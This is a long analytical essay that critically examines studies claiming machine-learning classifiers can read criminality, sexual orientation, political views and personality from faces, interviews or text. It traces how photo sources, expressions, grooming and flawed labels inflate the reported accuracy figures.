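According to the case study, the three criminals in the paper's six example photographs are frowning or scowling, while the three non-criminals are smiling faintly, and the average faces that Wu and Zhang computed for each group show the same difference. The sources of the photographs would explain it, since people usually pick a flattering picture for a company website but not for a police file.

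Wu and Zhang answered that they had controlled for smiles and sad expressions, though not for fainter ones. Their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles in the computed faces, even when prompted, and said only that the non-criminals looked somewhat more relaxed. Wu and Zhang suggested that the disagreement might be cultural. But they had conceded most of the criticism, because a relaxed face is also a passing expression, and a man may well be more relaxed in front of his employer's photographer than at a government office.

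The smile explanation is still a hypothesis. It is based on only a few pictures, and it doesn't explain the difference in the distance between the eyes. But it is more plausible than the idea that criminals have differently shaped lips, because it requires only that people smile more in website photos than in ID photos, as we would expect.

Other critics objected to any attempt to predict criminality from faces. In *Physiognomy's New Clothes*, Agüera y Arcas, Mitchell and Todorov placed recent attempts within the history of scientific racism and argued that the models were deeply flawed. The AI researcher Kate Crawford called Wu and Zhang's paper "literal phrenology" in The Intercept's *Troubling Study Says Artificial Intelligence Can Predict Who Will Be Criminals*. Wu and Zhang rejected the charge of racism. They also opposed any practical use of their classifiers, because they calculated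 that most of the people flagged would be innocent. They said they only wanted to learn whether machines could acquire human first impressions of faces.

The design does not fit that motive. To model first impressions, researchers need labels that record what viewers think of each face, but these labels recorded whether the photograph came from the police. Wu and Zhang had cited Todorov's research to support their idea. Bowyer and colleagues reply that this research concerns what people think of a face, not whether they are right.

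### The same design with human judges and newer networks

The same flaw can make human judges look more accurate than they are. Bowyer and colleagues describe a study by Valla and others in which people seemed able to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces, but the study mixed mugshots with photographs of students on a campus. In a later study that took its photographs from a single source, accuracy was low but still above chance.

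Researchers have also kept using the design for classifiers. Alshahrani, Albarakati and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Feasibility of Neural Networks for Criminal Propensity Detection*, compared photographs of Illinois prisoners with faces from FEI, one of the collections that Hashemi and Hall had used, and reported 93% accuracy. To reduce the risk of false associations, they divided each face into regions such as the ears, nose and mouth. But a picture of a nose carries traces of its source just as a picture of a whole face does. Their classifier also had to name the region in each picture, so the 93% partly reflects its ability to tell a nose from an ear. They cite Bowyer and colleagues' paper as demonstrating the potential of such systems.

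### What the label records

Even if a researcher photographed everyone with the same camera, in the same room, with the same expression, the classifier would still learn to predict a police or court record rather than criminality. The NIST mugshots show people police had arrested, and Bowyer and colleagues searched the database's documentation for the words "criminal", "convicted" and "guilty" but found none of them. Police also took mugshots of Rosa Parks and Martin Luther King Jr. after arresting them for peaceful protest.

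Convictions are better evidence of a crime, but courts sometimes convict innocent people. About 95% of US convictions follow a plea deal, and 15% of people later proved innocent had pleaded guilty. Researchers also can't verify that the people in a non-criminal group have never committed a crime. In Wu and Zhang's study, the meaning of the "criminal" label is unclear. They described the men as convicted, but 330 of the photographs came from notices about wanted suspects, and their counts of violent and non-violent offenders add up to 771 rather than 730. They later called treating convictions as the truth "a serious oversight".

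If such errors were random, they would mostly make a real pattern harder to find. Errors that depend on a person's face are worse, because they can create a pattern where none exists. *Calling Bullshit* suggests that a classifier trained on convictions might learn which faces are "convictable". *The relationship between facial attractiveness and perceived guilt across types of crime* (Kramer, Jarvis and colleagues, 2023) reviews some evidence for this from real cases. More attractive women were less likely to be arrested and convicted, and prisoners sentenced to death looked less trustworthy to raters than those serving life. But laboratory results are mixed. In the paper's own experiment, attractiveness had no clear effect on how volunteers rated the guilt of 60 men shown in courtroom clips.

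*Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2024) gives the most detailed evidence that faces matter in court. Ludwig and Mullainathan trained a network on mugshots from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, to predict whether a judge would jail the defendant before trial. All the pictures came from one sheriff's office and had the same grey background, and nobody appeared in both the training and the test set. The network's AUC was 62.5%, far below Wu and Zhang's 95.4%. The tasks differ, but we would expect a gap in this direction if differences between sources had inflated Wu and Zhang's figure.

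Even this modest score corresponded to a large difference in treatment. Judges jailed defendants in the highest-scoring quarter 20.4 percentage points more often than those in the lowest. The gap in jailing rates between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes was only 4.8 points. Judges were more likely to release defendants who looked well groomed or had heavier faces.

Ludwig and Mullainathan stress that they claim to predict only judges' decisions, not defendants' behaviour. Among defendants whom judges released, the network's scores were related to rearrest, but only about half as strongly as they would be if judges were responding to faces purely as a sign of risk. The relation is also hard to interpret because police decide whom to arrest and may react to faces as judges do. Ludwig and Mullainathan tentatively conclude that the network had mostly detected judges' errors.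 A developer who used jail records as labels for criminality would build those errors into the classifier.

Bowyer and colleagues think that no choice of labels could make it possible to recognise criminals by their faces. They imagine five photographs of one person, taken before the person has ever thought of committing a crime (A), after deciding to commit one (B), after committing it (C), in prison (D) and after release (E). A developer must choose which photographs to label "criminal". Labelling all five assumes that people are born criminals and that it shows in their faces. Starting at B assumes that deciding to commit a crime changes the face, starting at C assumes that committing it does, and starting at D assumes that being convicted does. A developer who starts at D must also decide whether release changes the face back. Changes in the law raise a similar difficulty, because they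 alter who counts as a criminal without altering anyone's face. Marital rape, for example, became a crime in US states only between the 1970s and the 1990s.

This is a convincing argument against the claim that the classifiers detect criminals, but it doesn't rule out a weak statistical link between faces and convictions. Photographs show a person's approximate age and usually their sex, and young men are convicted far more often than old women. A classifier could therefore do better than chance on perfectly matched photographs even if no one is born a criminal.

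## Why can classifiers guess sexual orientation and political views from photographs?

In the criminality studies, the photographs of criminals came from different sources than the photographs of other people. The best-known study of sexual orientation, Kosinski and Wang's *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation*, avoids that flaw. It used about 35,000 photographs posted on a US dating website by white people who had described themselves there as gay or straight. Kosinski and Wang, both at Stanford, announced the work in September 2017 as a warning about privacy. Two other researchers have obtained broadly similar results with their own sets of photographs.

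A classifier's high score on dating photographs could mean three things. The photographs may contain information about sexual orientation, in anything from make-up to lighting. The faces themselves may contain it, in which case a classifier would still succeed if everyone were photographed without make-up by the same camera. Or there may be a biological link, in which something that influences orientation before birth also shapes the face. The high score establishes only that the photographs contain information about orientation, and the other two claims need separate evidence.

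### The result and two replications

Kosinski and Wang started with VGG-Face, a network that other researchers had trained to recognise celebrities. It turns a photograph into 4,096 numbers, which should be similar for any two pictures of the same person. They condensed these to 500 and fitted a simple formula that weights each number to estimate the probability that the person is gay. Then they tested the formula on people it had not been fitted to.

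With one photograph per person, the AUC was 81% for men and 71% for women. With five, it rose to 91% and 83%. (Even so, in Kosinski and Wang's simulated group of 1,000 men, about half of the 100 highest-scoring men were straight.) Human judges reached 61% for men and 54% for women. In their summary, Kosinski and Wang compare the judges with the five-photograph figures, but the one-photograph figures are a fairer comparison. The formula also learned from thousands of labelled examples from the same website, so its lead over the judges doesn't show that it detected something in the face that people cannot see.

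In *A Replication Study*, Leuner (2018) repeated the work with 20,910 dating photographs of people from many countries. In the Northwestern University dissertation *Where Do We Come From?*, Dawei Wang (2022) repeated it with about 32,000 photographs of white users of a US dating site.

| AUC | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Kosinski and Wang, one photograph | 81% | 71% |
| Kosinski and Wang, five photographs | 91% | 83% |
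| Leuner, one photograph | 68% | 77% |
| Leuner, three photographs | 78% | 88% |
| Dawei Wang, all photographs of each person | 66% | 70% |
| Dawei Wang, five photographs | 80% | 73% |
| Human judges in the original study | 61% | 54% |

Leuner's replication has a weakness that the original lacks. More than nine in ten of Leuner's downloaded photographs of gay people came from two sites for gay users only, while all those of straight people came from a general site. Leuner acknowledges that websites may compress pictures differently, leaving traces that a classifier can detect. Some of the score may therefore reflect the website, just as Hashemi and Hall's network may have detected the camera that digitised the mugshots. Dawei Wang's replication is better evidence because all its photographs came from one site. Wang's scores are mostly lower than the original's, but far enough above 50% to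 leave little doubt that dating photographs carry information about sexual orientation.

The labels make the task easier than it would be in the general population. Kosinski and Wang left out bisexual people, and Leuner left out anyone interested in more than one gender. Everyone labelled gay had said so on a dating profile. Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, argue that such work strips the context from something intrinsically social. This matters for the privacy warning because people who hide their orientation may also avoid looking gay in photographs, and none of these scores measures how often a classifier would identify them.

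### Glasses, make-up and camera angles

In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell noticed obvious differences between the average faces that Kosinski and Wang had computed for each group. The average straight woman seemed to wear eyeshadow, while the average lesbian did not. The average gay man wore glasses. To see whether such habits differ between the groups, the researchers asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions about their appearance and way of life, and also asked about their gender and sexual orientation.

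Lesbians used eyeshadow much less than straight women. Gay men and lesbians wore glasses more often than straight people, and were more likely to say they liked how they looked in them. Among men under 31, those attracted to women were 75% more likely to have a beard or moustache than those attracted to men.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues then tried to pick out the lesbian from pairs of one lesbian and one straight woman, using only the survey answers. If just one of the two wore eyeshadow, they guessed that she was straight, and otherwise they flipped a coin. This was right 63% of the time. Adding six more questions, on make-up, lipstick, long hair, short hair, glasses and outdoor work, raised the figure to 70%, compared with 71% for Kosinski and Wang's classifier with one photograph. Guessing that the taller woman was the lesbian was right only 51% of the time. Lesbians in the survey were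 about four times as likely to be over six feet tall, but so few women are that tall that the difference hardly ever helps.

The survey shows that, for women, self-presentation carries enough information to produce a score like the classifier's. It doesn't prove that the classifier used the same cues, because the people who answered the questions were not the people in the photographs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give no comparable figure for men, for whom the original classifier was more accurate.

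Leuner tested some of these cues one at a time. Of the straight men in the collection, 57% had facial hair, compared with 44% of the gay men. When Leuner equalized these proportions, the AUC for men fell only from 68% to 67%, so facial hair was not the main cue. Doing the same for glasses made just as little difference, but that test was less informative because 20% of both gay and straight men already wore them. Among the women, 20% of those who were gay and 4% of those who were straight wore glasses, but Leuner had too few photographs of straight women in glasses to run the test.

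Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also suggested that straight men tend to photograph themselves from slightly below, which makes the chin look larger and the forehead smaller, and straight women from above. They inferred this from how clearly the nostrils showed in the average faces. Leuner found only weak correlations between sexual orientation and the angle of the head, none above 0.16. But Leuner had discarded photographs in which the head was tipped more than 10 degrees, so the test could not detect any effect of steeper angles. Leuner's checks make it unlikely that any one of these habits explains the result for men, but they don't rule out a combination of many habits.

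Another of Leuner's tests is less decisive than it sounds. The three critics had photographed themselves twice, changing their glasses, facial hair or make-up and the camera angle to look more stereotypically gay or straight. Leuner ran three classifiers on the six pictures, and each gave both pictures of a person the same label. Leuner put the probability of this happening by chance at 1 in 512, but that assumes the classifiers are independent and that each is as likely to label any picture gay as straight. A classifier that gave most pictures the same label would often pass. With only three people, the test shows little more than that these changes don't always change a classifier's label.

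### What is left when the face is gone

Leuner also shrank each cropped photograph to a grid of 25 coloured squares, too coarse to show the shape of a nose or jaw. A classifier trained on these grids had an AUC of 63% for men and 72% for women. A classifier that used only the positions of 83 points on the face did no better, at 62% and 72%. A classifier can therefore score well above chance without measuring facial shape, although differences between the websites may have contributed to this result.

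Dawei Wang's tests avoid that problem. In one, Wang covered more and more of each photograph with a rectangle that grew from the centre outwards. Prediction was still better than chance when only a border of 3.3% of the picture remained. In another, Wang blurred the photographs step by step. At 16 by 16 pixels the AUC was about 62% for women and 59% for men, and prediction stayed above chance even when each photograph was reduced to a single average colour.

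Kosinski and Wang had argued that their classifier ignored the background, and published heat maps in which the face mattered most. Dawei Wang's results are compatible with this, because they came from fitting a new formula to each set of covered or blurred photographs. They show that information was available outside the face, but they don't show that the original classifier relied on it.

If the cues are mostly habits of dress and photography, they may not last. Communications of the ACM's *When Machine Learning is Facially Invalid* points out that such a classifier may depend on the make-up and expressions of one time and place. Kosinski and Wang reply that the threat to privacy is much the same even if grooming explains everything, because people make many of these choices without thinking. Their reply is fair, but it requires only that the photographs carry information, so it gives no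 reason to believe that bone structure carries any.

### The case for face shape and hormones

Kosinski and Wang accept that gay and straight people groom themselves differently, but think their faces also differ in shape. Their best evidence is a classifier that used only the outline of the face, which is hard to change by grooming, and still had an AUC of 75% for men and 63% for women. They also say that VGG-Face was trained to recognise the same person across many pictures, which should make it less sensitive to passing details, and that their classifier did about as well on Facebook photographs.

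None of this isolates the face. People choose their Facebook pictures too, and the outline of a face in a photograph changes with the camera angle and the smile. VGG-Face's output also reflects passing details. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues report that Tom White, a researcher in New Zealand, could use it to tell happy expressions from neutral ones 92% of the time, and to pick out every face turned to the right among 576 test images. Leuner's replication also casts doubt on how much the outline reveals. In the original study it was at least as informative as any other part of the face, but in Leuner's it was among the least informative, and the eyes were the most. A fixed difference in jaw shape should have shown up more consistently, though Leuner's collection covered more countries and ethnic groups and included some transgender women.

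Kosinski and Wang favoured a biological explanation, the prenatal hormone theory. According to this theory, exposure to androgens (male sex hormones) in the womb affects both sexual orientation and facial development, so gay men should have somewhat feminine faces and lesbians somewhat masculine ones. The average faces in their study matched this prediction. The gay men had narrower jaws, longer noses and larger foreheads than the straight men, and the lesbians had larger jaws and smaller foreheads than the straight women.

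The theory is weaker on two details for which the critics had data. Kosinski and Wang had suggested that low exposure to androgens before birth might explain why the average gay man's beard was fainter. But in the survey, men in their 40s who were attracted to men had just as much facial hair as other men of that age, which suggests the difference comes from fashion rather than hormones before birth. Kosinski and Wang had also linked the straight men's darker skin to testosterone. A simpler explanation is that straight men in the survey were 29% more likely to work outdoors. Dawei Wang found another explanation by measuring the brightness of the face and the background separately. Straight men's photographs were darker than gay men's in both places, to a similar degree, and testosterone could not have darkened the background.

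Kosinski and Wang have become more cautious about the theory. The Conversation's *Gay-identifying AI tells us more about stereotypes than the origins of sexuality* quotes them saying that their results "provide strong support" for it. In their later note, they say that the results are consistent with the theory but don't prove it, and that this match between results and theory supports the validity of the classifier. They now use the theory to support the classifier instead of the reverse, but they add no evidence. Differences in camera angle predict much the same average faces, so the match can't show which explanation is right. The sociologist Philip Cohen, cited in Undark's *Facing Facts*, likewise concluded that the study doesn't contradict the theory but gives it little support.

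### Political views

In 2021 Kosinski made a similar claim about politics. PsyPost's *Facial recognition technology can predict a person's political orientation with 72% accuracy* (2021) reports that the study covered 1,085,795 faces. About 860,000 of them came from a US dating website and the rest from Facebook, according to Munthe (2026). The 72% in the headline is an AUC.

Age, sex and ethnicity are visible in a face and related to political views, so a classifier could do better than chance by estimating these alone. Controlling for them would still leave differences in sunglasses, beards and flattering angles, because people had picked all the photographs to represent themselves.

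That choice can have a large effect. In the study of guesses about wealth mentioned earlier, switching from dating photographs to standardised ones removed nearly four-fifths of people's advantage over chance. The study tested human judges, but a classifier can use the same cues.

Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2023), in *Facial recognition technology and human raters can predict political orientation from images*, removed most of these cues. They photographed 591 people, with an average age of 22, at a private US university. Participants put on a black T-shirt, took off their jewellery, shaved off any facial hair and wiped their faces until no make-up came off. They tied their hair back, sat at a fixed distance from the same camera and relaxed their faces. A five-item questionnaire with very high reliability (0.94) measured how liberal or conservative they were.

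The researchers first adjusted the questionnaire scores for political views to remove differences that age, sex and ethnicity could predict. They then used a face-recognition network to predict each person's adjusted score, with a formula fitted to everyone else's data. The predictions correlated 0.22 with the adjusted scores, compared with 0.21 for human raters, so the network had no real advantage over people.

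A correlation of 0.22 accounts for about 5% of the variation. Kosinski and colleagues convert the 2021 study's AUC of 72% into a correlation of 0.38, and the same conversion turns 0.22 into an AUC of roughly 62%. The standard conditions may have caused the drop by removing cues, but the network was also trained on 590 examples instead of about a million, and the study cannot separate these two possible causes.

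Kosinski and colleagues then applied the formula to profile pictures of 3,401 politicians from the US, the UK and Canada. The correlation fell to about 0.13, equivalent to an AUC of about 57%. This correlation is weak, but it is hard to dismiss as an accident of one group of students. Make-up and camera angles can't easily explain it either, because the formula came from photographs without those differences. However, politicians are an unusual group. Left-wing and right-wing voters may prefer different-looking candidates, as Kosinski and colleagues point out.

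This is the best evidence in the dispute that faces themselves carry some information about a hidden trait, but it leaves several explanations open. The researchers recorded ethnicity only as white or not white, so finer differences in ancestry could link faces to politics. They also did not control for family income or body weight, and conservatives in the study tended to have larger lower faces, which could reflect weight as well as bone.

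For sexual orientation, there is less evidence from standardised photographs, and neither replication used them. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite studies in which people guessed no better than chance from well-controlled pictures, while Kosinski and Wang say people do about as well with laboratory photographs as with dating ones. Dawei Wang thinks both facial shape and self-presentation probably contribute, but concludes that dating photographs cannot settle questions about facial shape.

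Even a proven link between faces and politics might not be innate. Kosinski and colleagues describe three ways it could arise. People may treat someone with a large jaw as dominant until that person starts to behave and think accordingly. Habits that go with political views, such as smiling, drinking or eating well, may gradually change the face. Factors such as genes, hormones or poverty may influence both facial features and political views. They cite twin studies in which genes account for more than half the variation in facial features and in political orientation. But those studies do not show that the same genes affect both, and photographs cannot establish this either.

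## Can a model measure personality from a face, an interview or a text?

Most models said to measure personality score people on the Big Five, the set of broad traits that psychologists use most. *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* defines openness as curiosity and imagination, conscientiousness as organisation and responsibility, extraversion as sociability and energy, agreeableness as compassion and trust, and neuroticism as anxiety and emotional volatility. Some researchers score neuroticism in reverse and call it emotional stability.

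Questionnaires measure these traits by asking people how far they agree with statements about themselves. *Perception of Faces and Elaboration of Gender and Victim/Aggressor Stereotypes* uses a ten-item version, with two statements per trait, each answered on a scale from 1 to 5. For extraversion, one statement is about being reserved and the other is about being sociable and at ease. Answers to the first are reversed, so a 2 becomes a 4. If the same person answers 5 to the second, their average for extraversion is 4.5. Longer questionnaires have more statements per trait, so one careless answer matters less.

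A researcher can instead ask observers to rate the person. *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments* (Hickman, Bosch and colleagues, 2021) describes the errors each method tends to produce. People know their own thoughts and feelings, but they like to think well of themselves, and job applicants have a reason to exaggerate. Observers can see that someone talks a lot but not that the person lies awake worrying. In the paper's data, self-ratings and observer ratings of the same people correlated 0.33 for extraversion and only 0.09 for conscientiousness. A model that perfectly matched one set of conscientiousness ratings would therefore barely match the other.

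### Photographs labelled with questionnaires

Kachur, Osin and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Big Five personality traits using real-life static facial images*, used people's own questionnaire answers as labels. They advertised on social networks for Russian-speaking volunteers, who filled in a 75-item questionnaire and uploaded photographs of themselves in return for a free personality report. The researchers asked for a neutral expression and no make-up. After removing careless questionnaires and unusable pictures, they had 31,367 photographs of 12,447 people.

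One neural network turned each photograph into 128 numbers that stay roughly the same across pictures of the same person. A second network learned to predict the five trait scores from those numbers. The researchers tested it on 505 men and 740 women who were not in the training data. Correlations between the predictions and the questionnaire scores ranged from 0.14 (openness in women) to 0.36 (conscientiousness in men) and averaged 0.24. Given two random people, a network with that average correlation would correctly pick which of them scores higher on a trait 58% of the time. Errors in the questionnaire explain little of the inaccuracy, because correcting for them raises the highest correlation only to 0.39.

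Kachur and colleagues compare the network's accuracy with that of human judges. In earlier research, ratings by close relatives or colleagues correlated between 0.30 and 0.49 with people's self-ratings, and ratings by strangers between −0.01 and 0.29. The network's average is near the top of the range for strangers. Facevue's chief executive claimed that a selfie gives about the same accuracy as a friend, which is higher than the network achieved.

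The photographs therefore carry a little information about how people describe themselves, but Kachur and colleagues concede that they cannot separate the effect of the face from the effects of make-up, camera angle, slight expressions and the other choices people make when they photograph themselves.

The network's scores also correlate with one another differently than the questionnaire scores do. In the questionnaires, more agreeable people tended to be slightly more open (correlations of 0.20 for men and 0.23 for women), but in the network's scores they tended to be less open (−0.32 and −0.24). Among women, conscientiousness and neuroticism correlated −0.51 in the questionnaires and −0.77 in the network's scores. Random error could weaken these correlations, but it should not strengthen or reverse them.

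Kachur and colleagues suggest that consistent differences in picture quality, or a shared biological basis, might explain why the predicted traits are so closely related. Age might also explain it. The volunteers were between 18 and 60, and older adults tend to describe themselves as more agreeable and conscientious, and less neurotic and less open, than younger adults do. A network that had partly learned to guess age would therefore produce scores related in this way. The researchers trained separate networks for men and women, so sex cannot have inflated the result, but they report no baseline that used age alone.

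In *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* (2024), Andrews, Smart and Birhane criticise the study's researchers for treating the network's accuracy as confirmation that personality is related to facial appearance. They accept that such models find real patterns, but object that the researchers did not rule out other explanations for them. They also dispute the claim that the network avoided the unreliability of human raters, because the volunteers who supplied the labels were rating themselves.

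### From face scores to salaries

*AI Personality Extraction from Faces* studied MBA graduates with a newer version of this network, which Kachur's team had retrained on 128,453 people. The scores predicted the graduates' careers only weakly. On their own, they accounted for 1.2% of the variation in business school rank among women and 0.1% among men. The salaries are estimates that a data company calculated from each person's job title, employer, location, experience and seniority. The study therefore shows that face scores are related to the kinds of job people get, but it has no direct evidence about what employers pay them.

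The researchers found the combination of face scores that best predicted pay, then compared graduates in the top fifth on that combined score with those in the bottom fifth. Among men, the difference in pay was 10.9% after controls for graduation year and race. It fell by more than half, to 4.6%, when the researchers also controlled for attractiveness, as rated by software, and for features of the photograph such as blur, glasses, expression and apparent age. Among women, the same additional controls reduced the gap from 11.5% to 8.6%, and further controls for age and school reduced it to 4.7%.

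Controlling for race increased the men's gap from 8.4% to 10.9% and hardly changed the women's. But the study used broad racial categories that software inferred from names and photographs, so finer differences in ancestry could still explain some of the gap. The gap that remains after all the controls could reflect personality, or attractiveness and grooming that the software measured badly.

For 273 graduates, the researchers also had an earlier photograph, taken on average eight years before, and the scores from the two photographs were fairly similar. This consistency doesn't show that the scores measure personality, because they could instead reflect attractiveness or ancestry, which are also stable.

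A better argument for the scores is that they relate to achievement in some of the same ways as questionnaire scores. With both, conscientiousness is associated with better academic results and extraversion with worse ones. However, face-based agreeableness was associated with a better school among men and a worse one among women.

The correlations between the scores are also odd. Among the men, the scores for extraversion, conscientiousness and openness correlated with one another at between 0.64 and 0.74, so it is doubtful that they measure three different traits. Agreeableness and conscientiousness correlated at −0.30 among the men and 0.51 among the women. In the Russian volunteers' questionnaires, the correlation was about 0.40 for both sexes. Any differences between American business graduates and Russian volunteers would not obviously explain why the relation between these two traits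 reversed only for men.

### Trustworthiness in old portraits

Other models learn from onlookers' impressions instead of questionnaires. Safra, Chevallier, Grèzes and Baumard (2020) trained an algorithm to imitate people's ratings of how trustworthy faces look, then applied it to European portraits painted between 1500 and 2000. Its ratings rose over time. Spanton and Guest (2022), in *Measuring Trustworthiness or Automating Physiognomy?*, object that the researchers treated this rise as a sign that people had come to trust one another more. A sitter who looks trustworthy to modern viewers may not have been trustworthy, let alone trusting. Safra and colleagues later noted in their data files that the algorithm rates only perceived trustworthiness.

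It may not even do that well. The researchers had trained it on computer-generated white faces, and its ratings of photographs of real people correlated only 0.22 with human ratings. Spanton and Guest add that most of the human raters were modern Westerners, whose impressions people in the 1500s may not have shared, and that few people in any period could afford a portrait. The claimed link with democracy was not statistically significant in one set of portraits, and in the other it disappeared when the passage of time was controlled for. A simpler explanation for the rise is that sitters and painters came to prefer different expressions as fashions in portraiture changed.

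Research on video often uses the same kind of label. *Your Face Mirrors Your Deepest Beliefs* (Gloor, Fronzetti Colladon and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest to predict the Big Five from 10,000 clips, each 15 seconds long. The winners reported an accuracy of over 91%, but online workers had supplied the labels by guessing the personalities of the people in the clips.

Gloor and colleagues wanted better labels, so they gave 85 people questionnaires and recorded their facial expressions during 15 short films. They report predicting personality and moral values with an accuracy of "up to 86%". That figure is the best of many results, since they measured 22 traits and values. They also sorted people into high, medium and low groups of unequal size, so a program that always named the largest group could be right much more than a third of the time. They tested on a tenth of the participants,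 or about eight people, so one person could move the accuracy by 12 points.

### Video interviews

Employers already use software that scores recorded interviews. To test whether such software can measure personality, Hickman and colleagues trained the same kind of model on both self-ratings and observers' ratings. They collected mock interviews from three groups of online workers and students, 1,073 people in all. Student raters with an hour or two of training rated each person on the Big Five. The study calls these raters interviewers, although they only watched the recordings. Most interviewees also rated themselves. Software then extracted what people said, how they sounded and how they moved their faces and heads. The researchers fitted a formula that weighted these cues to predict each rating.

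The models trained on self-ratings predicted poorly. Within each group, their scores for new people correlated 0.10 on average with those people's self-ratings. When Hickman and colleagues applied them to another group, who had answered different interview questions, the average was between 0.07 and 0.09. Models trained on the interviewers' ratings averaged correlations of 0.41 within a group and 0.37 in a new one. Their correlation for extraversion in new groups was 0.64.

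The researchers also had 99 students do the same interview twice, about two weeks apart on average. Scores from the two interviews correlated 0.46 for models trained on self-ratings and 0.50 for those trained on interviewers' ratings, both well below what personality questionnaires achieve. The emotional stability scores from the self-rating models were more consistent, correlating 0.76 between interviews, but they correlated only 0.10 with self-rated emotional stability in new groups. The models were responding to something lasting, such as a person's voice or way of speaking, that had little to do with how emotionally stable people said they were.

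In a harder test, Hickman and colleagues took two models trained on different groups of people and compared one model's scores for the first interview with the other's scores for the second. For extraversion, the correlation was 0.66 when the models were trained on interviewers' ratings and 0.02 when they were trained on self-ratings. An applicant's extraversion score from a model trained on self-ratings would therefore depend almost entirely on which group had supplied those ratings.

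The interviewer-trained models also distinguished between traits to some extent. In new groups, the models' trait scores correlated 0.37 on average with interviewers' ratings of the same trait and about 0.20 with their ratings of other traits. But the models only narrowly passed the strictest of Campbell and Fiske's comparisons, because different traits measured by the same method correlated about 0.31 on average.

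Because these models learned to predict viewers' impressions, they may share the viewers' mistakes. For example, interviewers who rated conscientiousness may have been responding to how articulate people were as much as to how diligent they were. In the two student groups that reported their academic records, self-rated conscientiousness correlated 0.22 and 0.25 with high-school grades, but only between −0.02 and 0.06 with scores on the SAT, a US college entrance test. Interviewer-rated conscientiousness correlated only 0.09 and 0.10 with grades, and between 0.08 and 0.24 with SAT scores.

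The models could have learned to do the same. SIOP's *Research Brief of Hickman et al.'s (2022) Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, a summary from a society of workplace psychologists, notes that the models gave higher conscientiousness scores to people who used longer words and said "OK" and "yes" less often. It adds that the study did not measure job performance or test for bias against any group. Most of the interviewees were students, so age probably explains little of the result. Sex could explain more, because the cues to extraversion included loudness and smiling, which can differ between men and women.

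Commercial products may respond to much less relevant things. The Bavarian broadcaster BR tested Retorio's software, which scores the Big Five from short videos, and found that glasses, a headscarf or a bookshelf in the background changed the scores. A bookshelf might indicate openness, but an applicant can add one for the video, and putting on glasses does not change anyone's personality. Hickman and colleagues' models could not have used a bookshelf, because the researchers chose the cues in advance and did not include the background.

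### What people say and write

Models have predicted self-rated personality better from written or spoken words than from faces. Hickman and colleagues compare their models with earlier work by Park and colleagues (2015), who predicted the Big Five from the language people used on social media.

| Input | People behind each model | Label | Average correlation with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (Kachur and colleagues) | about 11,200 in total, with men and women modelled separately | Self-rating | 0.24 |
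| Video interviews (Hickman and colleagues) | 170 to 382 | Self-rating | 0.10 |
| Video interviews (Hickman and colleagues) | 317 to 432 | Interviewers' rating | 0.41 |
| Social media text (Park and colleagues) | nearly 70,000 | Self-rating | 0.38 |

The table is not a fair comparison of the inputs. Park and colleagues had training data from far more people than Hickman and colleagues, and a social media account may contain years of writing, whereas the interviews lasted a few minutes. The two rows for video interviews are easier to compare, because the recordings and the method were the same and the numbers of people were fairly similar.

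Large language models no longer need a labelled collection for this task. Peters and Matz (2024), in *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, gave people's Facebook posts to general-purpose models from OpenAI and asked for Big Five scores. The scores agreed modestly with the users' own questionnaires. Those models are several generations old, so the result is weak evidence of how well current ones would do.

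Text probably reveals more about personality than a face does. Hickman and colleagues draw on psychologist David Funder's account of how people judge personality, in which a cue is useful only if it is relevant to the trait and available to the judge. Conscientiousness consists of things like planning, finishing work and keeping promises. A portrait shows none of these, though it may show whether someone is well groomed.

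Suppose an interviewer asks an applicant about a long project, as Hickman and colleagues did with one group. She says that she drew up a schedule, noticed in the second week that a supplier was late and found another one. If her account is true, it describes conscientious behaviour. One project is a small sample, but the interviewer can ask about a second, and the employer can check her account with a former colleague. Inferring conscientiousness from the shape of her jaw would require a separate theory of how jaw shape is connected to planning, which a colleague could not confirm.

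This argument is about what a text can support, but a particular model may not use the text that way. Hickman and colleagues' models mostly counted words and phrases. On average, verbal cues made up 54% of the weight in the conscientiousness models and 34% in the extraversion models. One of the cues to extraversion was the number of words a person said, which can reflect how much time they had to prepare.

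A language model can judge personality from the events a text describes, but it can also use the writer's apparent age, sex or education. Someone who mentions her grandchildren reveals something about her age and sex. If older people in the sample rate themselves as more conscientious, a model could do better than chance by guessing her age and ignoring what she did. It could also apply stereotypes about older women learned from other people's writing. To show that a score reflects more than age and sex, researchers would have to compare it with a prediction from those two alone, and check that it still distinguishes between people of the same age and sex.

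People can also make up their answers. Hickman and colleagues excluded two online workers who had read their answers aloud from a website, and some students re-recorded theirs three times or more to make a better impression, even though no job was at stake. A real applicant has more reason to rehearse or to have a chatbot write the answer. Even a model that interpreted every word correctly would then be scoring a description of events that may never have happened.

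## How can one find out which cues a classifier uses?

The weights of a neural network aren't labelled "smile" or "grey hair", so researchers have to find out by experiment which cues a classifier uses. They can change the photographs they give to a finished classifier, and if its score drops, it relied on what they changed. Or they can train a new classifier on only part of each photograph, as Dawei Wang did with the borders of dating pictures, to find out how much information that part contains.

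### Where the photographs came from

Collections of pictures differ in ways their makers never intended. Torralba and Efros (2011) showed this in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* with a game called Name That Dataset. They took 1,000 pictures from each of 12 collections used in object recognition research and trained a simple classifier to tell which collection a picture came from. It was right on 39% of new pictures, where guessing would give 8%. Some collections had more city streets or more countryside, so Torralba and Efros repeated the test using only cars, cropped from the pictures in five collections. The classifier still identified the right collection 61% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. One collection had more side views of cars, and another had a lot of racing cars.

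Newer networks are far better at Name That Dataset, the game of identifying which collection a picture came from. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) used three huge collections of internet pictures and reached 84.7% accuracy, against 33.3% for guessing. A network with only about 7,000 weights reached 72.4%. If a study takes pictures of people with a trait from one collection and pictures of people without it from another, a network can score well just by recognizing the collection, as Bowyer and colleagues' classifier probably did with mugshots.

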